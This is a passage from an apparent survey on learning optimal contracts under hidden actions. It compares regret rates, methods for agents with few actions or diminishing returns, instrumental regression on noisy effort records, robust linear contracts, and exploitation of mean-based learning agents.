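Ho and colleagues compare the zooming method with a fixed grid in a case where each worker either makes an effort or doesn't, and workers' costs vary smoothly. The zooming method's regret grows like T^(3/5), while a fixed grid can do no better than T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, those rates imply average losses per round of about 0.004 and 0.03 after a million rounds. This case is favourable because a slightly larger bonus persuades only a few more workers to make an effort, so profit doesn't jump. In less favourable cases, the zooming method's guarantee is no better than a fixed grid's.

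The method is also measured only against a chosen list of candidate contracts, such as those that pay in whole cents, and Ho and colleagues couldn't say in general how far the best candidate might fall short of the best contract. They also required pay to rise with quality, which can exclude the best contract. *Learning Approximately Optimal Contracts* (Cohen, Deligkas and Koren, 2018) bounded the shortfall for identical agents, but only by also requiring that pay rise by no more than value does from one outcome to the next.

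### A safe direction for every contract

Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2023) removed these restrictions in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*. They found that every contract has a safe direction, even when it sets a separate payment for each outcome. The principal moves in that direction by raising each payment by the same small percentage of her profit on that outcome.

In the example, the principal makes 1 on the outcome worth 1 and 7 − 3 = 4 on the outcome worth 7. To move 1 percent in the safe direction, she adds 0.01 to the first payment and 0.04 to the second. The gap between the payments is now 3.03, so the agent still takes action 3, and her expected profit drops only from 3.5 to 3.465. If she had added only the 0.01 to the first payment, her expected profit would have dropped by about thirty times as much.

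This works because she is in effect giving the agent 1 percent of her profit. He preferred his old action under the old payments, so he will switch only if the new action brings him more through the extra 1 percent, which means it also brings her more profit. She can therefore lose at most the 1 percent she gives away.

For linear contracts, this direction is a higher share, and an evenly spaced grid is enough. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and there are a million rounds. The principal could test about 100 shares, one percentage point apart. Some share on the grid is at most one point above the best share, so using it loses at most 0.01 a round, or 10,000 in total. The principal also loses roughly √(100 × 1,000,000), or 10,000, while finding the best of the 100 shares. A finer grid would reduce the first loss and increase the second. Balancing the two gives regret of about T^(2/3) over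 T rounds, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a better rate if the agent may have any number of actions.

When a contract sets several payments, the principal can safely change it only in directions within a narrow cone around the line towards the principal's own values. To keep the loss near ε, a step of length ε can deviate sideways by only about ε². The principal therefore needs to test enough contracts that at least one lies inside the best contract's cone, whichever contract that is. At a precision of 0.1 with three outcomes, an ordinary grid has about 1,000 contracts. The grid that Zhu and colleagues use has about 100,000, ignoring constants.

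With m outcomes, the resulting regret grows like T^(1 − 1/(2m+1)). This was the first guarantee to cover all contracts with payments between 0 and 1, any number of actions and any mix of agents. But the number of rounds needed for a given average loss grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhu and colleagues also showed that no method can beat a rate of T^(1 − 1/(m+2)), and concluded from this lower bound that the exponential growth is unavoidable.

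### Two ways to count outcomes

The meaning of m differs slightly between the two formulas above. Most of these models include a null outcome, in which the agent delivers nothing. Ho and colleagues exclude it from m. Zhu and colleagues include it in the statement of their theorems, but their proof of the lower bound uses m outcomes plus the null outcome.

Because of this difference, the lower bound as stated gives T^(3/4) for a job that either succeeds or fails, while the proof supports only T^(2/3). The smaller figure is correct, because a method now exists with regret of about T^(2/3). Dütting and colleagues repeat the original formula in their survey, so a reader who takes m there as the total number of outcomes will get too high a lower bound.

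Ai and colleagues found a second problem in the proof for cases with three or more outcomes. The proof slightly lowers the cost of one action and then identifies the contracts under which the agent should choose it. It checks each payment separately, as if the full cost reduction could offset a small loss on each one. But the losses add up and the agent gets the reduction only once, so under some of those contracts he would choose a different action. The conclusion was right but needed a new proof.

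### The settled rate

Ai and colleagues supplied that proof in September 2026, along with a better learning method. Together, the proof and the method establish that for m outcomes, including the null outcome, the lowest regret any method can guarantee grows like T^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors. The last column below ignores those factors and all constants.

| Outcomes, including null | Earlier guarantee | Settled rate | Rounds until the average loss is 0.01 |
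|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(4/5) | T^(2/3) | 1 million |
| 3 | T^(6/7) | T^(3/4) | 100 million |
| 5 | T^(10/11) | T^(5/6) | 1 trillion |
| 10 | T^(20/21) | T^(10/11) | 10^22 |

By the same calculation, a principal whose regret grows like √T needs only 10,000 rounds. A platform that handles a million jobs a day would need one day if there are two possible outcomes, 100 days if there are three, and about 2,700 years if there are five.

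The guarantee holds even if a different type of agent arrives in each round and the principal never learns his type. Bollini and colleagues proved that learning can be hopeless under similar conditions in general Stackelberg games, and Poiani and colleagues, who prove related results, call it surprising that contracts are easier. One reason is that a principal can always bring the agent's interests closer to hers by giving him a small part of her profit, an option that a leader in a general Stackelberg game may not have.

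### How the new method works

The method starts by removing one payment from the problem. Adding 0.1 to every payment costs the principal 0.1 and doesn't change how the agent ranks his actions, so she only needs to consider contracts whose lowest payment is zero. That leaves m − 1 differences between payments to learn. If two actions tie, the agent might choose a different one after the payments change. Ai and colleagues prevent this by shifting the contract slightly in the direction that settles any tie in the principal's favour.

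Next, they use the fact that the agent's behaviour can jump in only one direction. Suppose he chooses one action under an old contract and another under a new one. Each action must be the best for him under its own contract. If we write this as two inequalities and add them, his costs cancel. The sum shows that, on the whole, outcomes whose pay has risen become no less likely relative to the rest. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. In the example, raising the pay for the outcome worth 1 by 0.01 raised its probability from 1/6 to 1/2. The inference also holds for the average behaviour of many different agents.

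The third step changes how the principal measures the distance between contracts. The worker from the last section switches from careless to careful work when the payment for success reaches 0.625. Careful work always succeeds and careless work succeeds one time in five, so the principal's average earnings per round rise from about 0.075 just below that payment to 0.375 at it.

Ai and colleagues add the payment to the probability of success it produces, and call the sum a Minty coordinate. Just below the switch, the sum is about 0.625 + 0.2 = 0.825. At the switch, it is 0.625 + 1 = 1.625. The two contracts have almost the same payment, but their sums differ widely, as do their profits. Since a higher payment never makes success less likely, two contracts with similar sums have similar payments and similar probabilities of success, so their profits are also similar.

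The principal doesn't know the probability of success, so she can't calculate the sum of that probability and a given payment. Instead, she picks a target sum and searches for a payment that produces it. After each job, she adds the payment to the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, and compares the total with her target. She adjusts the payment by half the difference after the first job, a third after the second, and so on.

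Suppose her target is 1.7. She starts by offering nothing, and the first job fails. The total is 1.7 too low, so she raises the payment by half of that, to 0.85. The worker is now careful and succeeds, which makes the total 1.85. This is 0.15 too high, so she cuts the payment by a third of that, to 0.80. The next two jobs lower the payment to 0.775 and then 0.76, and it approaches 0.7, where the total is 1.7.

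The search also works reasonably well when no payment produces the target. With a target of 1.6, the payment stays around 0.625, mostly just above the switch and sometimes just below it. The success rate settles at 0.975, because 0.625 + 0.975 = 1.6, and the principal earns about 0.366 a round. She loses less than 0.01 a round by setting her target 0.025 below the ideal sum of 1.625. A fixed payment of 0.60, which is 0.025 below the ideal payment, would earn her only 0.08 a round.

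The principal doesn't know which target is best, so she sets up a grid of targets and runs a separate search for each. In every round she continues the search with the highest average profit so far, plus an allowance for searches she has seldom tried, and pauses the others. With m outcomes, each target is a list of m − 1 numbers, so a grid with spacing ε has about N = (1/ε)^(m−1) targets. Over T rounds, she loses about Tε in profit because of the spacing and about √(TN) from choosing among the targets. The two losses balance when ε is T^(−1/(m+1)), which gives the settled rate of T^(m/(m+1)).

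### Why no method can do better

To prove the lower bound, Ai and colleagues construct a set of cases that are very hard to tell apart. In the baseline case, the agent has many actions, and no contract earns the principal more than 1/2. Each of the other cases slightly lowers the agent's cost of one action. The agent then chooses that action in one small region of contracts, where the principal can earn a little more than 1/2. Everywhere else, he behaves exactly as in the baseline.

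A principal who posts a contract outside the region therefore learns nothing about where it is. Inside the region, the outcome probabilities differ from the baseline by only about ε, so she needs about 1/ε² rounds to detect the difference. With m outcomes, there are about (1/ε)^(m−1) possible regions, and in the worst case she has to check most of them. If ε is 0.01 and there are two outcomes, she needs about 10,000 rounds in each of about 100 regions, or a million rounds in total. With five outcomes, there are about 100 million regions and she needs about a trillion rounds.

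The hard cases require an agent with many possible actions. At ε = 0.01, the agent in the construction has 26 actions besides doing nothing if there are two outcomes, and 26⁴, or about 457,000, if there are five. These cases don't describe an agent with only two actions, such as a proofreader who can either read carefully or skim.

The figures for rounds also depend on constants that the rates leave out. With two outcomes and a million rounds, the lower-bound proof guarantees a regret of at least about 2 once its constants are included, while the rate alone suggests 10,000. The logarithmic factor in the method's guarantee is about 120,000 at that length, which makes the guarantee useless there. The true number of rounds could therefore be far above or below the table's figures. The theorems establish more firmly that, over long enough games, each additional outcome multiplies the worst-case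 number of rounds needed for an average loss of 0.01 by about 100.

The method is impractical for more than a few outcomes. With five outcomes and a spacing of 0.01, it would run about 130 billion searches. The principal offers no payment in the first round of each search, and she must start every search before continuing any, so she would offer nothing for the first 130 billion rounds.

### The cost of finer categories

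These results matter to anyone who decides how finely to grade work. A client who replaces "pass" and "fail" with five grades can write more precise contracts, and if she knew the agent's costs and probabilities, she would do at least as well as before. But she has to learn more payments, which takes far longer in the worst case. Ai and colleagues measure only the added learning time and leave readers to work out the benefit for each application.

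In the first section's example, the benefit depends on which outcomes the principal combines. The best contract pays nothing for the outcomes worth 0 and 1, so she could combine them and still earn 3.5. If she instead combined the outcomes worth 1 and 7, she could no longer reward action 3 over action 2, because both actions always produce one of those two outcomes. Her best contract would then pay 1 for either outcome and earn her 3. She would need the table of probabilities to know which pair to combine, and a principal who is still learning doesn't have it.

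She may sometimes be able to guess from the task. Ho and colleagues suggest grouping outcomes of similar value, such as false positives and false negatives in a labelling job. They add that some work, such as translating a sentence, is hard to grade finely anyway.

The principal could instead keep the fine grades and use a linear contract, so that she has only the share to learn. With ten outcomes and a million rounds, the settled rate implies an average loss of about 0.28 against the best contract, again ignoring constants, while linear contracts would lose about 0.01 against the best linear contract. On these figures, the linear contract is better unless the best linear contract earns at least 0.27 less than the best contract of any kind, which is a large gap when no outcome is worth more than 1.

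### What the theorems assume

Zhu and colleagues and Ai and colleagues both assume that a new agent arrives in every round, drawn from a fixed population. Ai and colleagues allow almost any costs, actions and mix of types, but a given contract must always produce the same average behaviour, whatever the principal offered earlier.

Ho and colleagues doubt that this will always hold for real workers. Frequent price changes might alter what workers expect to earn, and some workers may try to game the system. A requester with very many tasks might also change who takes part in the market. Ho and colleagues left these effects out because they found them hard to model and saw little evidence on which model would be realistic. Their method can still work with some irrational behaviour, because it assumes only that a larger pay increase for reaching a given level of quality makes workers as a group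 more likely to reach it.

The assumption of an unchanging population becomes harder to defend as learning takes longer. A platform that needs a day to learn can probably treat its workers as the same throughout. Over 100 days, some workers will leave, others will gain skill and rival employers will change their pay, so part of what the platform learned early on may be out of date before it finishes.

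The settled rate is also for the worst case, in which the principal knows only that agents respond to pay in their own interest. A principal can often learn much faster if it knows more, for example that the agent has only a few possible actions or that extra effort has steadily diminishing returns.

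## Theorems on assumptions that make hidden actions easier to learn about

The hard cases that produce the rates in the last section require an agent with a huge number of actions. Few real workers have that many ways to do a job, and a client often knows something about the ways they have. Several theorems show how much faster the client can learn with such knowledge.

### An agent with few actions

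*Learning Optimal Contracts* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent with a small number of actions, n. The outcome probabilities change only when the agent switches action, so the possible contracts fall into at most n regions, each corresponding to one action. If the principal knows where the regions meet, she can calculate the best contract in each one with a linear program instead of searching by trial and error.

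The principal can't see which region a contract is in, so she posts it many times and counts the outcomes. In the first section's example, suppose she gets the outcome worth 7 in 205 of 400 jobs when she pays 2.5 for it, and in 330 of 400 when she pays 4. Samples of this size are usually accurate to within about five percentage points, so the agent has almost certainly taken two different actions. If a third contract produces the outcome 51 percent of the time, she assigns it to the same region as the first.

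Bacchiocchi and colleagues call these groups "meta-actions", because one group may contain several actions whose outcome probabilities are too similar to tell apart. Grouping them does little harm. If the agent sometimes chooses each of two such actions, they must also cost him nearly the same, or he would always choose the cheaper one.

A result that fits no group starts a new one, and a result that fits several groups merges them. The principal then has to restart her map of the regions, but this happens at most 2n times. She finds a border with the binary search from the second section, repeatedly testing the contract halfway between two contracts from different groups, but each test now takes many rounds. When the map is complete, she calculates the best contract and adds a small share of her profit to each payment, in case she has placed a border slightly wrong.

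With m outcomes and n actions, the principal's regret over T rounds grows like m^n × T^(4/5), apart from some smaller factors. The exponent doesn't depend on the number of outcomes, as it does in the general rate of T^(m/(m+1)). But the general rate is at least as good for four outcomes or fewer, and for more outcomes the factor m^n can make the new guarantee worse until T is very large. With ten outcomes and two actions, the factor is 100, and if we ignore all other constants, the new guarantee is better only after about 2 × 10^18 rounds. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing that the exponent needn't worsen with every added outcome than as a practical method.

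The guarantee also requires a cap on payments. Suppose careful work produces a certain outcome one time in a hundred, careless work never produces it, and the principal can observe no other sign of careful work. If careful work costs the agent 0.2, the principal has to pay 20 for that outcome. If she has only tried payments up to 10, she has seen no evidence that careful work is possible. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that without a cap, no fixed number of rounds is enough to guarantee a good contract.

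The cap itself can reduce what the principal earns. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?*, consider contracts that never pay more than the most valuable outcome is worth. In some cases, the best of these contracts earns the principal less than the best uncapped contract, and the difference is almost half of that outcome's value. Regret against the best capped contract doesn't include this loss.

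### A list of possible actions

*Online Contract Design With Unknown Technology* (ICML 2026) assumes that the principal knows a broad set of actions the agent might take, but not which of them are feasible. For example, a client who outsources the training of a model may know all the standard procedures but not which ones the provider has the staff and hardware to carry out. The paper's algorithm groups similar actions and uses the groups to calculate a contract. The number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas earlier methods could need exponentially many.

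The principal may have to get the list of actions from the agent, who often knows the most about the work. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) studies an agent who chooses which actions to disclose to a principal who doesn't realise there may be others.

In the first section's example, suppose the agent mentions actions 1 and 3 but not action 2. The principal then believes that any outcome other than 0 comes from action 3. One contract that looks optimal to her pays 2 for either of the better outcomes, which just covers the cost of action 3. The agent takes action 2 instead and keeps 1, twice what he would get under the true optimal contract. Her profit drops from 3.5 to 2.

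A principal who tracks outcomes could notice the problem, since she would get the outcome worth 7 only half the time instead of five times in six. It would still be safer to draw up the list from industry manuals or former employees, and to include doubtful actions.

### Effort with diminishing returns

Chen and colleagues allow the agent to have infinitely many actions if the actions meet two conditions. A costlier action must be at least as likely as a less costly one to reach any given level of quality, and each extra unit of cost must raise these chances by no more than the previous unit did. The first section's example meets both conditions, since the first unit of cost raises the chance of the outcome worth 7 by 1/2 and the second raises it by 1/3.

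Their algorithm uses threshold contracts, which pay a fixed sum if the outcome reaches a given level of quality and nothing otherwise. Suppose a worker can choose his probability of success, p, at a cost of p². If the principal pays r for success, the worker's best choice is p = r/2. The principal doesn't know this formula, but she sees him succeed 20 percent of the time when she pays 0.4 and 40 percent of the time when she pays 0.8.

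She can estimate what the extra 20 percentage points cost him. At a payment of 0.4, they would have earned him 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and he didn't make the effort, so they cost at least 0.08. At a payment of 0.8, they earned him 0.16, and he did make the effort, so they cost at most 0.16. The true cost is 0.12. Also trying payments of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 narrows the range to between 0.11 and 0.13. By repeating this for each level of quality, she can map what the agent can achieve at each cost without seeing his effort.

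The map is unreliable for actions that cost almost nothing, so the principal calculates the best contract from the map, adds a small share of her profit to each payment as a safety margin, and tests the result. If her profit is close to the forecast, she keeps the contract. If it is well below, the agent must have taken an action that isn't on the map, so she adds that action and calculates again. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this can happen only a limited number of times.

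To get within ε of the best capped contract, the method needs about m^11/ε^20 rounds, where m is the number of outcomes. This implies regret of about T^(20/21), an exponent that is better than the general one only when there are more than 20 outcomes. Even ignoring the dependence on m, reducing the average loss to 0.01 would take 10^42 rounds.

Chen and colleagues also consider a principal who has records of earlier projects that show both the action and the outcome. If there is a finite list of actions with known costs, the number of records she needs for a precision of ε grows like 1/ε^4 instead of 1/ε^20. At a precision of 0.1, ignoring all other factors, that is 10,000 instead of 10^20. Both are upper bounds, and a better method might narrow the gap, but the comparison suggests that records of past actions could greatly reduce the data she needs.

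Zuo (2024), in *New Perspectives in Online Contract Design*, also gets a polynomial guarantee for identical agents, under smoother conditions. The cost of effort rises more and more steeply, so the agent's effort changes gradually with his pay. The principal can then learn his costs and outcome probabilities by trying only linear contracts, and use them to calculate a contract with a separate payment for each outcome. Mallick, Vora and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design in Dynamic Principal-Agent Problem via Kernelized Bandits*, address the jumps in profit differently, by adding a random element to the agent's utility. They trace the jumps to the usual assumption that it has none.

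Diminishing returns are plausible for proofreading, where the first hour probably catches more errors than the third, but less so for a software project in which nothing runs until most of the code is written. An agent on such a project may go straight from no effort to full effort as his pay rises. The principal would then fill the gap in her map with intermediate levels of effort that he can't really choose, and her forecasts could be badly wrong.

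### Two actions and one unknown cost

Poiani and colleagues assume that the principal knows much more. The agent can choose high or low effort, and the principal knows the outcome probabilities for each but not the agent's cost. A firm might be in this position if it has itself trained classifiers using both the careful and the cheap procedure, and now wants to hire an outside provider.

The worker from the second section always succeeds when careful and succeeds one time in five when careless. Suppose careful work costs him 0.544, which the client doesn't know. He becomes careful when she pays at least 0.544/0.8 = 0.68 for success. She can earn 0.2 by paying nothing and accepting careless work, so she never wants to pay more than 0.8.

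She first offers 0.8 for ten jobs. Careful work would produce ten successes and careless work about two, so she takes more than six successes as a sign of care. The worker gets more than six. She then tests 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.65 in the same way, and of these he is careful only at 0.7. The lowest payment that makes him careful is therefore between 0.65 and 0.7.

If she paid the midpoint, 0.675, he would work carelessly and she would earn only 0.065 a job. So she adds a safety margin of 5 percent of her profit on a success, which raises the payment to about 0.691. He is now careful and she earns about 0.309, close to the best possible 0.32. With only one payment to set, she could have used the upper limit of 0.7 instead. The margin is more useful when there are many outcomes, because the cheapest contract that gives a slightly stronger incentive may then cost much more.

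The search loses her little even when careful and careless work produce similar results. If the success rates differ by d, each test takes about 1/d² jobs, but the wrong level of effort loses her only about d per job, so the whole search loses her about 1/d, apart from logarithmic factors. If d is smaller than 1/√T, she can ignore effort, pay nothing, and lose at most about √T over the whole game. Her regret is therefore about √T in every case, and no method can guarantee a better rate.

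If each round brings a new worker with a different cost, the best rate is T^(2/3), even if the costs follow no pattern. Each contract sets a cutoff, and only workers whose cost is below it make the effort, so the principal only has to search for one number, however many outcomes there are. For agents with more than two actions, Poiani and colleagues cite a rate of about T^(3/4), which holds only if workers' costs aren't bunched too closely.

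The method depends on the principal knowing the outcome probabilities. Suppose careful work costs a worker only 0.1 but succeeds half the time, while the principal still believes it always succeeds. At a payment of 0.8 he is careful, but he produces about five successes in ten jobs, so she probably concludes that he is careless and too expensive to motivate. She pays nothing from then on and earns 0.2 a job, although she could have earned about 0.33 by paying just over 0.33 for each success.

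### Linear contracts only

Zhu and colleagues prove that T^(2/3) is the best regret rate for linear contracts, using an agent whose number of actions, n, grows like T^(1/3). In *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards*, Bacchiocchi and colleagues reduce the rate to √(nT) when the agent has fewer actions than that.

The algorithm first searches for large jumps in the value the agent produces, which a principal can detect in relatively few rounds. It then discards the shares that are clearly worse, halves the size of jump it is searching for, and searches the remaining shares again. It doesn't search for tiny jumps, since missing one loses the principal little. Ignoring constants, the √(nT) rate implies an average loss of about 0.002 per round over a million rounds with three actions, compared with 0.01 for the older rate, and the two rates are equal with 100 actions.

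If effort varies smoothly, the number of actions no longer matters. Zuo's *New Perspectives in Online Contract Design* shows that for a job that either succeeds or fails, learning the best share to keep is the same problem as learning the best price for a product. A principal who keeps a larger share earns more per success but gets fewer successes, just as a shop that raises its price earns more per sale but makes fewer sales. She can therefore use existing pricing methods, with regret of about √T if her profit has a single, rounded peak.

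The worker whose cost is p² is an example. If success is worth 1 and the principal pays him a share r, she earns (1 − r) × r/2, which is highest at r = 0.5. A share of 0.45 would lower her profit only from 0.125 to about 0.124. Her profit doesn't jump as r changes, unlike in the first section's example.

### Changes in pay as an instrument

Many principals see the outcome and also have a rough record of the agent's effort, such as a timesheet or a customer rating. *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (Zuo, 2024) shows how to learn from such a record even when it contains large random errors.

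In this model, the agent divides his effort among several tasks. The principal pays a rate for each recorded unit of effort on each task, but she doesn't know how much a unit is worth to her. Suppose that doubling the agent's effort on every task multiplies his cost by 2^k. If the principal knew the value of a unit of effort on each task, the best rate for the task would be that value divided by k. This holds for agents of different skill as long as they have the same k, which Zuo assumes the principal knows.

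In an example with a single task, each unit of effort is worth 6 to the principal. Effort a costs the agent a²/2, so k is 2 and the best rate is 3. The agent's best response is to set his effort equal to the rate. The principal tries rates of 2 and 4, and the record is equally likely to be 2 too low or 2 too high.

| Rate | True effort (hidden) | Recorded effort | Principal's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
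| 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 24 |

An ordinary regression of benefit on recorded effort, with the line through zero, estimates the value of a unit of effort at 240/56, or about 4.3. The estimate is too low because much of the variation in the record is error, which has no effect on the benefit. Using this estimate, the principal would set a rate of about 2.1.

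She does better by comparing the two rates. When she raises the rate from 2 to 4, the average record rises from 2 to 4 and the average benefit from 12 to 24. The extra 2 units of effort therefore bring 12 more in benefit, or 6 per unit, which is correct. Economists call the rate an instrument because it changes the agent's effort but is unrelated to the errors in the record, so the errors average out.

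Zuo's estimator extends this comparison to many rates and tasks. For the true value of effort, the following quantity averages zero:

rate × (benefit − value × recorded effort).

The generalized method of moments picks the value that makes this average zero in the data. Here that value is the sum of rate × benefit divided by the sum of rate × recorded effort, which is 240/40 = 6.

To use the method, the principal has to vary the rates on purpose. With d tasks, Zuo has her set random rates for about d√T of the T rounds and then keep the rates she estimates to be best. Her regret grows like d√T, and no method can guarantee slower growth. Small errors in the final rates matter little because her profit changes smoothly around the best contract.

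The principal can learn much faster if she has two records of the same effort with unrelated errors, such as ratings from two customers, because one record can then serve as the instrument for the other. If agents also differ enough in what they are good at, she doesn't need to experiment with rates, and her regret grows only logarithmically with T.

The method works even when the record has large errors, as long as they don't depend on pay. Suppose the agent pads his timesheet by half a unit for every unit of the rate. The average records become 3 and 6 instead of 2 and 4, and the estimated value of a unit of effort falls from 6 to 4. A second timesheet wouldn't help if he padded it in the same way. Zuo assumes that the record is right on average and leaves biased records to future work. The principal must also avoid changing the rate for reasons that affect her benefit directly. If a shop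 pays more in December, when it would sell more anyway, the method attributes the extra sales to effort.

### A guarantee without learning

A principal who wants a guarantee from the start can instead use a linear contract. Dütting and colleagues explain Carroll's theorem, under which a linear contract is best when contracts are ranked by the lowest profit each could leave her, whatever unknown actions the agent may have.

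In the first section's example, the contract that pays 3 for the outcome worth 7 earns the principal 3.5 if the table lists every action. Suppose the agent also knows a free shortcut that produces that outcome slightly more than one time in six and otherwise produces nothing of value. The shortcut gives him slightly more than the 0.5 he gets from action 3, so he takes it, and her profit drops to about 0.67.

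If she offers a share of about 58 percent, action 3 leaves the agent about 1.46, so he will switch only to an action that pays him at least that much. Since his pay is a fixed share of the value, that action must produce a value of at least 1.46/0.58, or about 2.5. She keeps 42 percent of it, so she earns at least 1.07 whatever other actions he has. No other contract guarantees her more. But if he has no other actions, she earns only about 2.54 instead of 3.5.

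The linear contract is best partly because the principal considers every shortcut, however implausible. *Contracting with Unknown Technologies* studies less extreme uncertainty, under which the best contract may be a fixed share, a debt, or a mixture of the two, depending on how far the worst case is from what the principal expects. *Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (2024) studies a principal who is unsure only about the agent's costs, and looks for the contract with the smallest shortfall from what she could have earned if she had known them.

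In *Data-Driven Contract Design*, Rosenthal and Burkett study a principal who seeks a guarantee and has seen how output responded to some earlier contracts. She considers only the possibilities that fit those observations. In the example, suppose she has already paid 3 for the best outcome and received it five times in six. If she knows that this came from action 3 at a cost of 2, she can rule out the free shortcut, because the agent would have preferred it.

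### How the assumptions compare

Most of these learning methods also assume that the agent chooses his exact best response. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi et al., 2025) shows that learning is still possible in at least one natural setting when his choices are only close to the best. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Assumption | What the principal sees | Regret grows like | What can go wrong if it is false |
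|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has n actions, with n small | Outcome | m^n × T^(4/5) | With many actions, m^n makes the guarantee useless |
| She knows a list that includes all his actions | Outcome | Slower than T, with polynomial dependence on problem size | He may use an action that isn't on the list |
| Costlier effort gives better results, with diminishing returns | Outcome | T^(20/21) | She plans for levels of effort that he can't choose |
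| Two actions with known outcome probabilities, and one fixed unknown cost | Outcome | √T | She mistakes careful work for careless work and stops paying |
| The same, but the cost changes every round | Outcome | T^(2/3) | She sets the wrong cutoff |
| Linear contracts and n actions, with n at most T^(1/3) | Outcome | √(nT) | With more actions, the rate returns to T^(2/3) |
| Linear contracts, success or failure, and a smooth profit curve | Outcome | √T | Profit may jump between the shares she tries |
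| A record of effort on d tasks that is right on average, with k known | Record and benefit | d√T | Padding that rises with pay biases her estimates |
| Two such records with unrelated errors, and varied agents | Both records and benefit | log T | Shared errors bias her estimates, or similar agents reveal too little |
| She knows some actions, and any others are possible | Nothing needed | No learning | She gives up profit to insure against shortcuts that don't exist |

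## Theorems about an agent who learns or plans ahead

Almost all the theorems so far assume that the agent best-responds to today's contract. But a persistent agent who learns from experience may stick with an action because it used to pay well, even after the principal has changed the contract. One who plans ahead may turn down a good offer today so that the principal offers more tomorrow.

### An agent who goes by past results

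*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) uses an example in which a job is worth 1 to the principal if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Suppose first that the agent best-responds. If the principal pays p for a success, the agent nets p/2 − 1/6 from action 2 and p − 1/2 from action 3. He does nothing when p is below 1/3, takes action 2 when p is between 1/3 and 2/3, and takes action 3 when p is above 2/3. If the principal pays 1/3, she keeps 2/3 from each success, and half the rounds succeed. If she pays 2/3, she keeps 1/3, and every round succeeds. Both contracts earn her an average of 1/3 a round, and no fixed contract earns her more.

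Now suppose the agent is a mean-based learner. He tracks the total each action would have earned him so far and rarely takes an action whose total is clearly behind. Formally, if one action's total is more than γT below another's, he takes it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds T grows. Several standard learning algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which adjusts each action's probability after every round according to its payoff.

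The principal can take advantage of this. In a game of 1,200 rounds, she pays slightly more than 2/3 for each success in the first 600 rounds and nothing after that.

| After round | Total for action 1 | Total for action 2 | Total for action 3 | Principal's profit so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 900 | 0 | 50 | −50 | 350 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | −200 | 500 |

During the first half, actions 2 and 3 would both earn the agent about 1/6 a round. Action 3 is very slightly ahead, so he takes it. When the pay stops, action 3 loses him 1/2 a round and immediately falls behind. Action 2 loses him only 1/6 a round, so its total of 100 from the first half takes exactly 600 rounds to run out. He therefore switches to action 2 and works unpaid for the whole second half. The principal earns 500, or 5/12 a round, compared with 400 under the best fixed contract. The agent loses in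 the second half the 100 he gained in the first.

A mean-based agent best-responds to the average of all the contracts so far. The average payment falls from 2/3 halfway through the game to 1/3 at the end, and he takes action 2 throughout that range. An average payment of 1/3 would normally be enough only for action 2, but here the agent also took action 3 for the first half of the game.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that what they call a "free-fall" contract, which pays a fixed share for a while and then nothing, is the best possible plan against a mean-based agent if the job either succeeds or fails, or if the principal uses only linear contracts. Over any stretch in which the agent takes the same action, only the average pay matters, so the principal loses nothing by moving pay to the start of the stretch. This brings forward the pay that keeps the agent at the more productive action.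 The best plan is also easy to compute. The opening share and the final average share are both points at which the agent switches actions, so one only has to test each pair of such points.

The same strategy works in the first section's example. The principal pays 3 for the outcome worth 7 during the first two-thirds of the game, then pays nothing. A mean-based agent takes action 3 until the payments stop and action 2 after that, so the principal earns about 3.67 a round. She would earn 3.5 with the best fixed contract and 4 if she could see the agent's action.

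Pay-then-stop isn't always the best plan if the principal may change the payments in any way, rather than only scale them all together. Guruganesh and colleagues found a case with four actions and four outcomes where pay-then-stop earns at most 0.753 a round, while another sequence of contracts earns at least 0.764. They don't know whether any algorithm can find the best sequence in general.

The principal doesn't need to see the agent's actions to do this, because she fixes the schedule in advance and can work out his totals herself. But she needs to know his costs and the chances of success. The paper suggests she could easily learn these by sampling, but a mean-based agent's response to a trial contract depends on all the contracts before it, so the search methods of earlier sections would need changes.

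The trick also probably wouldn't fool many workers. A worker who reads in his contract that today's job pays nothing will stop working. Guruganesh and colleagues have vaguer incentives in mind, such as those of an intern who has to infer from people's reactions how much effort the job requires. A program that chooses only by its record of past payoffs would also be vulnerable. Guruganesh and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that real agents behave like learners of this general kind, but at least one is about bidders in repeated auctions, who face a rather different problem from paid workers.

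### Why a more careful learner avoids the trap

The exploited agent has no regret in the ordinary sense, which compares his result only with what he would have earned by taking a single action in every round. He ended with 0. Taking action 1 or action 2 throughout would also have left him with 0, and action 3 would have left him at −200.

Swap regret is a stricter test. For each action, it measures how much the agent would have gained by replacing it with another action every time he took it. He took action 2 in 600 unpaid rounds, and replacing it with action 1 in those rounds would have saved him 100. In a game ten times as long, it would have saved him 1,000. A no-swap-regret learner's swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so he can't keep working unpaid for half the game.

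Methods that keep swap regret low exist even for an agent who sees only the payoff of the action he took, but they learn somewhat more slowly than methods that keep only ordinary regret low. With n actions and T rounds, the best guarantee on swap regret is about n√T, compared with √(nT) for ordinary regret, so the bound for swap regret is about 1.7 times as large with three actions.

Against a no-swap-regret learner, no sequence of contracts earns the principal noticeably more than the best fixed contract. Guruganesh and colleagues take this result from earlier work on games in general. It also holds for any no-regret learner with only two actions, because having no regret is then equivalent to having no swap regret. For example, if a proofreader can only read carefully or skim, the principal can't earn noticeably more by varying the contract, even if the proofreader's no-regret algorithm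 is simple.

### When both sides gain

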